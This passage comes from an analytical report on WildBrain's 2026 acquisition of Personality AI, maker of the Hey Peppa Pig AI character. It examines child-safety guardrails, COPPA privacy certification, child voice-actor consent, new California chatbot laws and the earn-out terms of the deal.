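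Figures are needed because even a low error rate can let unsuitable replies through when many children are talking. Suppose that a language model gives one unsuitable reply in a thousand, and that the final check stops nine out of ten of those. One reply in 10,000 would then be unsuitable and reach a child. If Peppa attracted as much conversation as Hasbro's Ouija board, with 250,000 interactions in three days and one reply to each, children would hear about 25 unsuitable replies in that time. These error rates are invented, and the true ones could be much better or worse. Having guardrails is also not enough to show that a product is safe, since every toy that Common Sense Media criticised had them.

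Personality AI also says that it stores no voice recordings or personally identifiable information. If so, Peppa should not be able to greet a child by name the next day or bring up a pet's death a week later. This is good for privacy and may discourage attachment, but it makes faults harder to investigate, because the company has no recording to check if a parent complains about a strange reply. The company could keep anonymous transcripts instead, but WildBrain did not say whether it does.

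### One approved character for many products

WildBrain hopes to use the technology for much more than putting Peppa on a tablet. It describes Personality AI's products as "single-instance custom AIs" that customers can "build once and deploy anywhere". This means Personality AI makes one version of a character, the brand owner approves it, and toy makers, app developers and shops then pay to use that version.

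In traditional licensing, by contrast, each company designs its own Peppa products, and Hasbro approves the drawings and samples one by one. That is manageable for pyjamas, which do not change after approval. With talking toys, each company might choose a different language model and write its own instructions, so Peppa might be rude in one toy and unable to remember her brother's name in another. Hasbro would have to judge thousands of possible conversations with each toy.

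A single version gives the brand owner one personality to approve and one supplier to call when something goes wrong. The owner can also keep closer control after launch. On its sales page *For Studios & Licensors*, UG Labs, another company in this business, offers rules such as never showing Cinderella with a wolf, limits on the countries where a character is available, and the owner's approval before each launch. It also promises reports on the number and length of conversations, which an owner can use to calculate royalties. A toy maker's sales figures don't show whether children still play with the toys.

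The arrangement would also suit WildBrain, which could charge for Peppa's voice in each new product without creating the character again. But so far WildBrain has named only the Fire Kids tablets as a place where children can talk with this Peppa, and it has not shown that the same version works well elsewhere. A kiosk in a noisy shop will make more speech-recognition errors than a tablet in a bedroom, and a soft toy has no screen to show a child what to do next, so each product still needs testing.

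Approval is also likely to be ongoing, because WildBrain says that the characters will be "continually enhanced, expanded and renewed". A new language model or a longer knowledge base can change how Peppa answers, so the version a brand owner approved in December may behave noticeably differently by June. The owner would need the right to test each important update, and probably to refuse it.

A large owner of characters may also do the work itself. In June 2026 Hasbro set up a unit, Sixth Wall, to license AI versions of its characters to other businesses, starting with 11, including Mr. Potato Head, Megatron and the cast of Clue. According to Axios' *Hasbro to license AI versions of Mr. Potato Head, other characters* (2026), Hasbro is working with real actors and ElevenLabs, a company that makes synthetic voices. Hasbro said it was not aiming these products at children under 13 and was still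 exploring how to bring AI toys to younger ones. By then, Hey Peppa Pig had been on children's tablets for six months. Personality AI therefore seems useful to Hasbro for the youngest audience, where the risks are greatest, but buying the startup gave WildBrain no ownership of Peppa, and it can't count on getting the rest of Hasbro's characters.

### The voice actor's agreement

A single version of a character also needs a single voice, which a person usually has to supply. Personality AI says it works with brand owners and "voice talent" to create "a single, fully licensed AI". Ideally, an actor would record enough speech to train a synthetic voice and agree on how companies may use it, so the brand owner would not have to negotiate again for every toy. WildBrain did not name the performer behind Hey Peppa Pig's voice or describe the terms.

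Peppa is an awkward case because children voice her in the television series. On 22 June 2026, Britain's Agents of Young Performers Association published an *Open Letter to Studios and Producers* about contracts that a major studio had offered to child voice actors. The agents wrote that the studio insisted on a clause allowing it to use a child's voice through AI across all the commercial products of a long-running animated franchise. They argued that children cannot give fully informed consent, that a parent's approval should not become permission to copy a voice indefinitely, and that children's voices should be kept out of AI altogether.

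More than 900 people signed the letter within days, according to TheWrap's *UK Agents and Actors Rally Against AI Clauses in Contracts*, and the total later passed 2,000. Richard Ridings, the voice of Daddy Pig, was among them. The letter names no programme, but *Peppa Pig’s AI Voice Fight Raises a Bigger Question About Child Actors* (Ticong, 2026) connects the disputed terms with Peppa Pig. Hasbro said it could not comment on particular negotiations and called the protection of child performers "core to who Hasbro is". This does not show that Hey Peppa Pig uses a child's voice without proper consent, since it came out six months earlier and may be covered by a separate agreement.

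A brand owner can build a character once and use it anywhere only if the performer has agreed to uses that nobody has thought of yet, and the agents objected to that kind of open-ended permission. Hasbro could avoid the problem by hiring an adult who can sound like Peppa, or by paying a child for named products over a fixed number of years. The second option is fairer to the child but less convenient for everyone else, because every product that uses the voice needs a new voice when the agreement ends.

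Adult performers have objected as well. A licence for a character does not settle what a company owes to the people who perform it. In May 2025 the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA filed a charge against Llama Productions, an Epic Games subsidiary, over an AI-generated voice for Darth Vader in the game *Fortnite*. According to Proskauer's *SAG-AFTRA Strikes Back* (2025), the union complained that the company had introduced the voice without notifying the union or bargaining with it.

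### When the shared version goes wrong

A toy maker can withdraw a talking bear that says something terrible, but a fault in a shared Peppa could appear on the same afternoon in toys, apps and kiosks from unconnected companies. Parents would blame Peppa whichever company had made the product, and Hasbro would have to explain words that none of its staff had written.

A shared version is also easier to repair. Personality AI could correct the instructions once and, if all the products connect to its servers, change every Peppa within hours. With five separate versions, Hasbro would have to find out which ones had the fault and wait for each company responsible to fix its own. A single version is therefore the better design if the supplier tests it thoroughly and notices problems quickly.

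Until the repair is ready, the owner may have to switch Peppa off everywhere. A child using a tablet can open another game, but a family that has paid for a talking Peppa toy would be left with an ordinary soft toy. The contracts would have to specify who refunds the family.

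## What the privacy certification covers

The only outside check WildBrain cited for Personality AI's products is the startup's privacy certification from PRIVO, which WildBrain's announcement listed first among the benefits. PRIVO is a private company that assesses online services under the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). The act governs what companies do with children's personal data but sets no standard for whether Peppa's answers are true or safe.

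### Notice, consent and deletion

Congress passed COPPA in 1998, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces it. The current *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)*, published in the eCFR, protects children under 13. It applies to commercial online services aimed at them, and to any other service whose operator knows it is collecting their data. The FTC considers features such as animated characters when it decides whether a service is aimed at children, so a service with a talking cartoon pig on a children's tablet would clearly qualify.

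Before the service collects personal information, its operator must tell parents what it wants to collect and why, and must get their consent by a method that a child could not easily fake, such as a card payment, a signed form or a phone call with trained staff. Parents can later see the data, have it deleted and refuse further collection. The operator can't demand more information than an activity needs, so Peppa could not require a child to give a home address to play a counting game. The operator must also protect the data and delete it when it is no longer needed for its original purpose.

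Personal information includes names, addresses, device serial numbers and recordings of a child's voice. A company can be responsible for data that a contractor collects on its behalf, which matters for a product that involves Amazon, Hasbro and Personality AI. WildBrain did not explain which of them asks parents for consent. Amazon seems the natural choice, because parents already deal with it when they subscribe to Amazon Kids+.

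### A child's voice

Without an exception, a company would need a parent's consent before a child could speak to a talking product. The FTC first relaxed this requirement in its *Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding the Applicability of the COPPA Rule* (2017), which described when it would not take action over recordings of children's voices. The COPPA Rule itself now contains an exception.

A company may record a child without a parent's consent to answer the child's specific request. It must not use the recording for anything else or disclose it, and must delete it immediately after responding. It doesn't have to contact each parent, but its public privacy notice must explain how it uses the recordings and state that it deletes them.

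Suppose a boy asks Peppa to sing a song. The software sends his voice to a server, turns it into text, plays the song and deletes the recording, all of which fits the exception. If the company kept the recording overnight to find out why its software had transcribed "sing" as "sink", or used it to train its speech recognition, it would need his parents' consent.

A longer conversation fits the exception less clearly, because in a game Peppa may ask most of the questions, and a child who tells her that his favourite colour is green has not obviously requested anything. According to JD Supra, the 2017 policy did not apply when a service asked a child aloud for personal details such as a name or address. The current exception also requires that the company collect no other personal information. A separate exception covers device identifiers that a company uses only to run its service, but it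 has the same condition, and the rule does not specify whether a company can combine the two. A cautious company would get consent from parents at the start. WildBrain did not disclose whether Personality AI does this or relies on the current exception.

Personality AI promises not to store recordings or identifying information, either on devices or remotely. This goes further than COPPA, which lets a company with consent keep recordings for as long as it reasonably needs them. If Personality AI keeps this promise, a hacker who broke into its servers would find no stored recordings of children.

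However, COPPA still applies when software sends a child's voice to a server, because that counts as collection even if the server deletes the recording a second later. And if a girl tells Peppa her full name and street, deleting the recording does not help much while a transcript remains. To keep its promise, Personality AI also has to delete the transcript or remove the identifying details from it.

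WildBrain's statement also covers only Personality AI, but Amazon runs the tablets and the subscription service. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay a US$25 million penalty after the FTC accused it of keeping children's voice recordings for years and undermining parents' requests to delete data, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Amazon Kindle for Kids* (2023). That case predates Hey Peppa Pig, and there is no evidence that Amazon keeps children's conversations with Peppa. But parents would need to know what both Amazon and Personality AI store.

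### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the FTC published its first major update of the COPPA rule since 2013, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The changes took effect on 23 June 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply (White & Case, *Unpacking the FTC’s COPPA amendments*, 2025). Hey Peppa Pig came out between those two dates, and WildBrain bought the startup after the deadline.

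The rule now lists voiceprints as personal information. A voiceprint is a set of measurements that software can use to recognise a person by voice. Peppa would need something like one to tell twin sisters apart and greet each by name, though not to understand what they say. The exception for recordings would not cover this, because the company would be using a child's voice to identify her as well as to answer her. The company would have to ask her parents first.

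Parents also have more control over sharing. A company must get separate consent before disclosing a child's data to a third party, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The rule does not mention AI training, but these general terms seem to cover it. If Personality AI wanted to give recordings to the maker of a language model to improve that model, it could hardly argue that the disclosure was integral to a counting game. Parents could therefore refuse and still let their child play. Personality AI would not need separate consent to send data to a supplier that only helps run the game and uses the data for nothing else.

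Companies must now also publish a written policy on how long they keep children's data and why, and cannot keep it indefinitely. If Personality AI really stores no data, its policy should be short.

### How PRIVO checks its members

A company can show that it follows COPPA by joining a safe harbor program, a private certification scheme that the FTC has approved. An organisation that wants to run one sends its guidelines to the FTC, which invites public comment and decides within 180 days. The guidelines must protect children at least as well as the FTC's own rule. The program must review every member's privacy and security practices at least once a year and have a way to discipline members who break the guidelines. When the FTC (2004) approved PRIVO's program as the fourth safe harbor, it noted that PRIVO could withdraw a member's seal, end its membership or refer it to the authorities.

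The assessment starts with an audit of the product, its privacy policy and the member's agreements with other companies about data, according to PRIVO's *COPPA Safe Harbor Program*. PRIVO's staff also scan for tracking software. They report the risks they find and meet the member regularly until it has dealt with them. PRIVO then awards its seal and follows up with quarterly reviews and yearly audits. It also investigates eligible complaints. These checks are useful to parents because an auditor can at least ask for proof that a company has deleted a recording from its server, which parents cannot tell for themselves.

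The obvious weakness is that PRIVO sells its services to the companies it assesses, and it tells them that certification can help them "increase engagement and sales". According to PRIVO's *What is a COPPA Safe Harbor and why work with one?*, members also get time to correct faults, and in most circumstances they go through the program's own procedures instead of a formal FTC investigation. PRIVO denies that this is a "free pass", and a quick repair may well protect children better than a slow lawsuit. But PRIVO overstates the protection when it tells prospective members that a certified service is considered compliant. Under the rule, a member is compliant only if it follows the program's guidelines, and the FTC can still act against one that does not.

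Critics also complained of secrecy. Public Knowledge (2024), an American advocacy group, told the FTC that programs did not have to publish their members' names. The games company Miniclip claimed to belong to one program until mid-2019, although the program had terminated its membership in 2015. The amended rule makes such false claims easier to catch by requiring every program, since July 2025, to publish a list of its members and each website or service it has certified, and to update the list every six months. Programs also report to the FTC each year on members that have left and any disciplinary action. PRIVO argued in Bloomberg Law that it already listed each of its members' services.

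WildBrain described Personality AI as part of PRIVO's program and wrote that its products go through certification, but did not name any that had passed. To confirm that Hey Peppa Pig is certified, a parent would need to find the game itself on PRIVO's list, because the company's name alone would not show that PRIVO had assessed it. A certificate for a tablet game would not necessarily cover a later toy or kiosk, since these may use different microphones, suppliers and ways of reaching parents.

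One character can also fall under several programs. The ESRB, best known for its video game age ratings, lists peppapig.com among the services it has certified. One of WildBrain's own companies has belonged to a third program since July 2022, according to *Wild Brain Family International Limited*, by the Children's Advertising Review Unit (CARU), an American industry body.

All of these certificates are American, although Amazon also offers Kids+ abroad. PRIVO runs a separate program for the European Union's privacy law, which has no official safe harbor, but WildBrain mentioned only the American program.

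### Full compliance and a bad answer

A company can comply fully with COPPA while its talking character gives a child dangerous advice. Suppose a five-year-old in the garden, whose father has given his consent, asks her tablet, "Peppa, can I eat the red berries?" The software sends her voice to a server, turns it into text, deletes the recording at once and shares nothing. Peppa replies, "Yummy! Berries are my favourite!", but the berries are poisonous. An auditor who looked only at how the company handles data would find no fault.

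Personality AI's approved knowledge and moderation might well prevent this answer, but COPPA requires neither. *Foghorn Whistle Blows*, published by BBB National Programs, the non-profit that runs CARU, lists what a safe harbor program must be able to assess, such as parental consent, security and deletion. Nothing on the list concerns the accuracy of a character's answers.

CARU has already examined a generative character under these rules. It investigated whether the website and app for Buddy the Robot, a voice-based AI tutor for children under 12, complied with COPPA and CARU's own privacy guidelines. In February 2025 it announced that they now complied (*Following Children’s Advertising Review Unit Inquiry, Buddy AI Comes into Compliance*, 2025). Parents could then be more confident about Buddy's privacy practices, but the inquiry did not cover whether the lessons were correct.

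PRIVO may look beyond privacy in some cases. Its program includes an AI assessment "if applicable", and it also advertises AI risk assessments as a separate service that supports "responsible AI experiences". But PRIVO does not set out what a character may tell a child, and WildBrain did not mention such an assessment. A rival program, kidSAFE (2026), offers separate seals for COPPA compliance, safety and AI developers, which suggests that people in the business also see these as different.

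### Laws on what a character says

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it could challenge WildBrain if the claim that Personality AI's products are "rigorously tested" turned out to be false. This general power does not include specific rules for developers on how a product should converse with a four-year-old, but legislators have begun to write some.

California went furthest in 2026. On 10 September, 17 days after WildBrain bought Personality AI, Governor Gavin Newsom signed 13 bills to protect children online. One of them, SB 1119, limits how long minors can talk with chatbots and requires safety plans and built-in mental health resources. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, its operator must alert the child's parents, and operators that fail to act could be held liable. The law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide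 in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him tips, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, supported the law.

SB 1119 could well apply to Hey Peppa Pig, since Peppa talks with children, but this depends on how the law defines a chatbot and whether it exempts games. Nobody outside the company can yet compare Personality AI's time limits with California's. Alerting parents would be harder, because a company that stores no identifying information has no parent's address or phone number and would probably have to send the warning through Amazon. COPPA would not prevent such alerts, because it lets a company collect a parent's contact details without prior consent to protect a child's safety.

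Newsom also signed SB 867, which temporarily bans the manufacture and sale of toys with companion chatbots for children under 16. *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (Wiener, 2026) mentions AI soft toys that gave dangerous advice among the stories behind the new laws. Hey Peppa Pig is software on a tablet, so the ban probably doesn't affect it. The ban could affect a stuffed Peppa that used the same software, and toys were among the products WildBrain had hoped to supply. The company could argue that a character who plays set games is not a companion, but the argument would be weak if children could chat with her about anything.

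California laws usually take effect on 1 January of the following year unless they set another date, so companies may have had little time to prepare.

Congress has moved more slowly. The House of Representatives passed a package of children's online safety measures by a large majority in late June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). On 5 August a Senate committee approved four proposals of its own on addictive design and AI chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The two chambers do not appear to have agreed on a final law by early December, and any bill they have not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse.

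Some senators have proposed more specific rules. The SAFE KIDS Act, which John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced in June, would create a federal framework for the safety and privacy of children who use AI chatbots. Curtis was worried about children who rely on chatbots for emotional support, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) describes a bill from Andy Kim and Jon Husted that would require parental safeguards and ban companion chatbots from encouraging self-harm or having romantic interactions with children. The SAFE KIDS Act looks broad enough to cover Peppa. The Kim and Husted bill would apply only if she counted as a companion, and neither prohibition would have stopped her from recommending the berries.

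State legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. Ambrose opposes blanket bans because they can cut children off from useful tools, and prefers parental controls, transparency and safeguards against documented harms. This approach would suit a product like Elinor, the scripted cartoon rabbit who taught children some science. A ban is easier to defend for toys that very young children use alone, because nobody has yet shown that the safeguards work.

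Ambrose also warns that different rules in each state would complicate compliance. That would make it harder for WildBrain to build a character once and use it everywhere, as it wants to. The company could make Peppa meet the strictest state's rules everywhere, or maintain several versions and lose part of the saving from building her once.

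## 24 August 2026: the price and its conditions

When WildBrain bought Personality AI, nobody knew how strict such laws would become or how many brand owners would pay for a talking character, so WildBrain paid a modest sum at once and made four fifths of the maximum price depend on future revenue. If Personality AI misses every revenue target, the sellers still get about US$14 million.

WildBrain's shares closed at C$1.47 that day, which valued the company at C$311 million. At that price, and assuming an exchange rate of 73 US cents to the Canadian dollar, the parts of the deal were worth the following amounts.

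| Part of the price | US$ million | C$ million | Share of WildBrain's market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash at closing | 11.0 | 15.1 | 4.8% |
| One million shares at closing | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.5% |
| Payment after one year | 2.0 | 2.7 | 0.9% |
| **Total if no target is met** | **14.1** | **19.3** | **6.2%** |
| Largest possible earn-out | 56.0 | 76.7 | 24.7% |
| **Maximum** | **70.1** | **96.0** | **30.9%** |

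Journalists reported different prices for the deal because they counted different parts of it. Manfredi (2026) counted only the closing cash in the headline *WildBrain to Acquire Personality AI for $11 Million in Cash*. Adding the later payments brings the total to US$69 million, excluding the closing shares, for which WildBrain gave a number but no value. Hemmadi included those shares in writing that the deal "could top US$70M". With them, the total exceeded US$70 million by less than US$100,000, and only while a WildBrain share was worth more than one US dollar, or about C$1.37.

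### Cash and shares at closing

WildBrain took over the startup on the day it announced the deal, so the closing consideration, the part of the price due when a purchase takes effect, was owed immediately. After the Peanuts sale, the company could easily afford the cash part, which was about 13% of the cash that WildBrain (2026) had reported for the end of March.

WildBrain described the cash payment as "approximately" US$11 million because it was subject to working capital adjustments and holdbacks. Working capital is roughly the money a company has or will soon receive, minus the bills it must soon pay. For example, if the two sides had agreed that Personality AI should have US$500,000 of working capital at closing and it had only US$300,000, WildBrain would pay US$200,000 less. This discourages sellers from emptying the bank account or leaving bills unpaid just before they hand over the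 company. In many deals, the price also rises if the company has more working capital than agreed.

A holdback is a part of the price that the buyer keeps for a while in case something turns out to be wrong. WildBrain bought the company's shares, so the company it now owns is still responsible for any old debts and legal claims. A parent might sue over something Peppa told a child in January 2026, for example, or a former engineer might claim to own part of the software. Keeping back some of the price is much easier than recovering money from sellers who have already spent it. WildBrain did not disclose the size of the holdbacks or how long it could keep them.

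The one million shares were worth about C$1.5 million, less than a tenth of the closing consideration. They saved WildBrain a little cash and gave the sellers only a weak reason to care about the company's other businesses. If WildBrain's share price doubled, the sellers would gain about US$1.1 million, while the earn-out, which depends only on their own unit, could pay them up to US$56 million.

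New shares also reduce existing shareholders' stake in the company, here by about half a percent. The sellers can receive at most two million shares over the whole deal, which would offset most of the 2.2 million reduction in WildBrain's share count between March and August.

The sellers can't sell any of their shares for six months after receiving them. This lock-up mainly protects other shareholders, because few WildBrain shares are traded each day. Google Finance put the average at about 78,000 a day in September, so one million shares equalled nearly 13 days of trading, and selling them quickly could have pushed the price down. The lock-up on the first million ends in late February 2027, by which time WildBrain should have published three more sets of results. Six months is too short to keep the sellers invested until the AI business is proven.

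### The payment after a year

WildBrain must pay the sellers another US$2 million on 24 August 2027, regardless of the startup's revenue. It can pay with up to one million shares and must make up any difference in cash.

At the share price on the day of the deal, one million shares would cover about US$1.07 million, leaving US$0.93 million to pay in cash. At C$1.11, the lowest price in the year to September, the shares would cover US$0.81 million and the cash part would rise to US$1.19 million. At C$2.23, the highest price in that year, WildBrain would still owe about US$0.37 million in cash. The share price would have to reach about C$2.74 to cover the whole payment. WildBrain did not explain how it would set the share price, and an average over several weeks would be fairer than the price on a single day.

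The payment is a fixed amount in US dollars, so a fall in WildBrain's share price won't reduce what the sellers receive. The limit of one million shares protects existing shareholders, because without it WildBrain might have to issue two million or more if the price fell badly. The six-month lock-up applies to these shares too, so the sellers would have to hold them until February 2028.

WildBrain did not explain why it delayed paying this US$2 million. A year's delay gives the buyer time to find problems, and some contracts let the buyer subtract the cost of those problems from what it still owes. The delay may also encourage the founder to stay, though WildBrain announced no requirement to do so. The Canadian Press (2026) reported the payment as an agreed addition to the price, separate from the performance-based payments.

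### How the earn-out divides the risk

The largest part of the deal is an earn-out, a later payment that depends on how the business performs after the sale. WildBrain will pay the sellers up to a total of US$56 million in cash if Personality AI reaches certain revenue targets in calendar 2027, 2028 and 2029.

Earn-outs are useful when a buyer and a seller disagree about what a young company is worth. Suppose the founder expects thirty brand owners to order talking characters, but the buyer has seen only one such product on sale. If the buyer pays for thirty characters and the orders never come, its shareholders bear the whole loss. With an earn-out, the buyer pays for what it has seen and promises more if the founder is right. If Personality AI fails completely, WildBrain loses about 6% of its August market value, plus whatever it has spent on the business since, whereas it would have lost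 nearly a third if it had paid the maximum at the start.

The sellers also have to wait for the money. If WildBrain pays the US$56 million in three equal parts, in early 2028, 2029 and 2030, and the sellers could have earned 10% a year on it elsewhere, the payments were worth about US$44 million to them on the day of the deal. Any risk of not being paid in full would lower that figure.

The earn-out payments are far from certain, and the sellers no longer fully control the business that has to earn them. WildBrain can decide how many engineers the unit hires and how hard CPLG, WildBrain's licensing agency, promotes AI characters. WildBrain must also have the money when the payments fall due. The full earn-out would cost about C$77 million, roughly two thirds of the company's cash in March 2026. Sellers often ask a buyer to promise to fund the business properly, but WildBrain's announcement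 mentioned no such promise.

The founder, John Goscha, has some influence. He joined WildBrain's executive team, still runs Personality AI and reports to the chief executive, Josh Scherba. This should help him get the money and people he needs, but it also puts Scherba in an awkward position. If Goscha asks for ten more engineers in 2028, Scherba has to decide whether they would be good for WildBrain, knowing they might also help the sellers reach a target that would cost WildBrain millions.

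WildBrain had used an earn-out before, when it bought the animation company House of Cool in 2023. According to TBI Vision's *WildBrain closes $11.8m acquisition of animation firm House of Cool*, it paid C$5.25 million in cash and the rest in shares, with up to C$6 million more to come. That extra payment depended on collecting Canadian tax credits that House of Cool had earned before the sale, so the only doubt was whether the money would arrive. The earn-out for Personality AI's sellers instead depends on customers the company may not have yet.

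### Why a revenue target is a weak test

Revenue is what customers pay, before any costs. Suppose Personality AI sells US$10 million of AI characters in 2028 and spends US$12 million on staff, computing and safety checks. It would lose US$2 million but might still meet its revenue target, in which case WildBrain would cover the loss and also pay the sellers a bonus. AI characters carry this risk because every conversation uses computing power. A manager who needs more revenue could offer a toy maker unlimited conversations for a low fixed fee, and the costs would keep growing for as long as children played with the toy.

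A target can also affect the timing of a sale. If the unit needed US$10 million of revenue and had US$9.8 million by mid-December, its managers would have a strong incentive to offer a discount to a customer who had planned to sign in January. The incentive is stronger if narrowly missing the target means no payment than if the payment rises gradually with revenue. WildBrain has not disclosed which kind of target it agreed to.

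The sellers still had a good reason to prefer revenue to profit. Once a startup becomes part of a larger company, its profit depends partly on how the parent divides shared costs, while revenue is harder to manipulate this way. WildBrain could charge Personality AI for office space, lawyers and part of Scherba's salary, and a healthy profit could disappear even if the unit lost no customers.

A profit target could also be worse for children, because the quickest way for a small AI company to raise its profit is to spend less on testing and moderation. A revenue target does not reward such cuts, but it does reward launching more characters sooner. If customers pay by the minute, it also rewards keeping children talking, which would work against the startup's promise of time limits. The best solution would combine revenue targets with a minimum profit margin and a requirement that the products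 pass independent safety tests. WildBrain has announced neither condition.

Even revenue can be hard to define. If CPLG sells a client one package that includes a clothing licence, a toy licence and an AI character, someone has to decide how much of the fee belongs to Personality AI. The same problem arises if WildBrain uses the technology for its own Strawberry Shortcake, because one part of the company would be buying from another. The contract presumably has rules for this, since the sellers could otherwise lose millions because of how revenue is allocated.

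The targets are secret, so outsiders cannot judge the real price. If Personality AI needs only US$3 million of revenue a year to meet them, most of the earn-out is in effect a delayed part of the purchase price. If it needs US$50 million, the earn-out is unlikely to be paid. WildBrain has good commercial reasons for secrecy, because a customer who knew the targets could demand a discount every December. But it could have disclosed the startup's revenue for the past year, which would have given investors a starting point for judging the price.

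Shareholders will also struggle to follow the unit's progress. The targets cover calendar years, but WildBrain's financial year ends in June, so shareholders would need to add up quarterly figures from two financial years. They could do this only if WildBrain reported Personality AI's revenue separately. WildBrain does have to estimate the earn-out's likely cost in its accounts.

### What WildBrain hoped to gain

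WildBrain expects the business to bring in recurring revenue at attractive margins. It also expects the business to be "EBITDA accretive" in fiscal 2027, which means only that it should add some amount to the group's EBITDA.

WildBrain's expectation that the purchase will be accretive to EBITDA in fiscal 2027 is easy to meet, partly because EBITDA leaves out the purchase price and the gradual write-down of the acquired software. WildBrain later forecast adjusted EBITDA of C$28 million to C$32 million for the year, according to Quartr's *WildBrain (WILD) investor relations material* (2026). If the purchase contributed C$300,000, or 1% of the midpoint, WildBrain could truthfully call it accretive. To earn even a 10% annual return on the C$19 million it is certain to spend, WildBrain would need about C$1.9 million a year. The expectation also covers only about ten months, ending before the first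 earn-out payment could fall due.

The cash WildBrain paid at closing alone came to US$1 million for each of the 11 staff who joined it. A unit this small could become profitable with a modest contract. If each employee costs US$200,000 a year, including taxes and equipment, Personality AI would need US$2.2 million of annual revenue to pay its staff, and more to pay for computing. Amazon could easily afford a contract of that size, but nobody outside the companies knows what Amazon pays.

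It is also unclear how much of the revenue is recurring. If Amazon pays a yearly fee to keep Peppa on its tablets, the money should continue as long as the product does. If Amazon and Hasbro mostly paid to have the character built, much of that income ended when Hey Peppa Pig came out in December 2025. WildBrain said the startup had a "growing pipeline of prospective licensing engagements", meaning possible customers who may not have signed anything.

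Personality AI's known work depends on Amazon and Hasbro. If either ended the arrangement, Personality AI would lose the only product that WildBrain named in its announcement. Two months before the deal, Hasbro had set up its own unit to license AI characters, though not for children under 13. WildBrain bought the company before any public sign of a third customer, although startups often begin with one or two big customers, and good ones help to attract others.

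The strongest part of WildBrain's case is its sales network. CPLG's staff already talk to brand owners, manufacturers and shops around the world, while an 11-person startup would have to find these contacts one at a time. A client who wants Snoopy shirts in Germany might also be persuaded to try a talking character in a shop. WildBrain can also try the technology on its own brands, without waiting for another company to approve every reply. If a talking Strawberry Shortcake did well, CPLG could use it to reassure nervous clients.

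However, brand owners that use Personality AI now have to buy from a competitor. WildBrain's characters compete with theirs for children's attention and for space in toy shops, whereas Personality AI had no characters of its own to favour before the sale. To build an AI character, Personality AI needs to know how the owner wants the character to develop, which may include plans for an unannounced film or toy range. Once running, the product may also show how long children talk and which activities they like, even if it stores no personal data. Rival brand owners might hesitate to share this information with WildBrain, which owns Teletubbies.

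Some evidence suggests that this problem is manageable. The owners of Dr. Seuss and Angry Birds already use CPLG, and Sony kept WildBrain as a partner for Peanuts under a multi-year agreement, as Licensing International reported. But Sony negotiated that agreement as part of a larger deal to buy WildBrain's stake. A licensing agent also learns less about a brand than a company that builds the character's personality does. WildBrain could reassure clients by keeping their information away from the teams that manage its own brands, but its announcement did not mention such a barrier.

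CPLG has a conflict of interest of its own, because clients may ask it which AI supplier to choose and WildBrain now owns one of them. If a rival's software understood small children better, CPLG should recommend it, but WildBrain would make more money by selling Personality AI's, so clients would be wise to get a second opinion.

WildBrain also hopes that talking characters will increase demand for ordinary toys and programmes. This would be valuable, since toy licences earn high margins, but it is hard to measure because a child who talks with Peppa and later gets a Peppa doll might have wanted the doll anyway. The startup promises not to make money from children's personal data, so WildBrain can't use their conversations to find out. It could compare toy sales in places where the character is available with sales in similar places where it is not.

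WildBrain's announcement was less consistent about how much time children should spend with these characters. The company promised investors an "always-on experience" and "more continuous interaction between fans and brands", while telling parents that the products had time limits and did not encourage "co-dependence". These claims are compatible if "always-on" means only that a child can come back tomorrow for another ten minutes. But the sales case is stronger when children talk for longer, and WildBrain did not explain whether longer use or the limits would take priority.

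### The risks WildBrain listed

WildBrain warned that it might fail to combine the startup's staff, technology and customers with its own. The purchase could bring unexpected costs, liabilities or disruption and distract managers from other work. Important employees, customers or suppliers might react badly, and competition or regulation could reduce the benefits. Personality AI might also perform worse than expected.

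Companies attach warnings like these to almost every purchase, partly to protect themselves if investors later complain that they were misled. Some of the warnings are unusually relevant to this purchase. If two of the 11 employees left, Personality AI would lose nearly a fifth of its staff, and perhaps the only person who understood how Peppa's safety checks worked. The warning about regulation proved relevant within three weeks, when California restricted chatbots for children and temporarily banned toys with companion chatbots.

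WildBrain did not specifically warn that a character might give a child dangerous advice or encourage an unhealthy attachment. General words such as "liabilities" could cover the legal costs, but the damage could easily go beyond a lawsuit. If a talking Peppa told a child to eat something poisonous, parents might stop buying from WildBrain, and other brand owners might take their ordinary licensing work away from CPLG. A purchase worth 6% of the company could therefore harm much more than 6% of its business, and WildBrain should have told investors so plainly.

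### The share price

Hemmadi described WildBrain's shares as "mostly flat" on the day, although Manfredi's article had appeared by 11:19 a.m. Toronto time, leaving investors several hours to react.

The flat share price was a reasonable response to a purchase of this size. If investors had thought WildBrain was wasting all of the C$19 million it was certain to pay, the shares should have fallen by about nine cents, or 6%. If they had expected the startup to transform the company, the shares should have jumped. The flat price suggests that they considered the deal roughly fair or too uncertain to value. This is weak evidence, however, because few shares change hands. In September, an average day's trading was worth only about C$120,000.

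According to Baystreet.ca's *WildBrain Ltd*, the shares then rose to C$1.66 by 10 September, 13% above their price on the day of the deal. By 22 September they had slipped back to C$1.55. The rise to C$1.66 added about C$40 million to WildBrain's market value, more than twice the minimum cost of Personality AI. The purchase should not be credited with all of that gain, because WildBrain was due to publish its annual results on 23 September and investors may have been buying in the hope of good news about the rest of the company.

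### No talking Teletubbies yet

WildBrain spoke of using the technology for "both owned and partner IP", meaning its own characters and those of its clients, but did not announce an AI version of Teletubbies or any other character it owns. Hemmadi reported a plan to develop interactive products from WildBrain's own brands, without naming a character or a date.

Teletubbies would be an attractive choice for publicity because the series turns thirty in 2027. But conversation would be difficult, since the characters speak in baby talk and many of their fans are too young to speak clearly. Strawberry Shortcake talks in full sentences and has slightly older fans, so she would be much easier to start with.

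## September to December 2026: results, guidance and Disney's hiring

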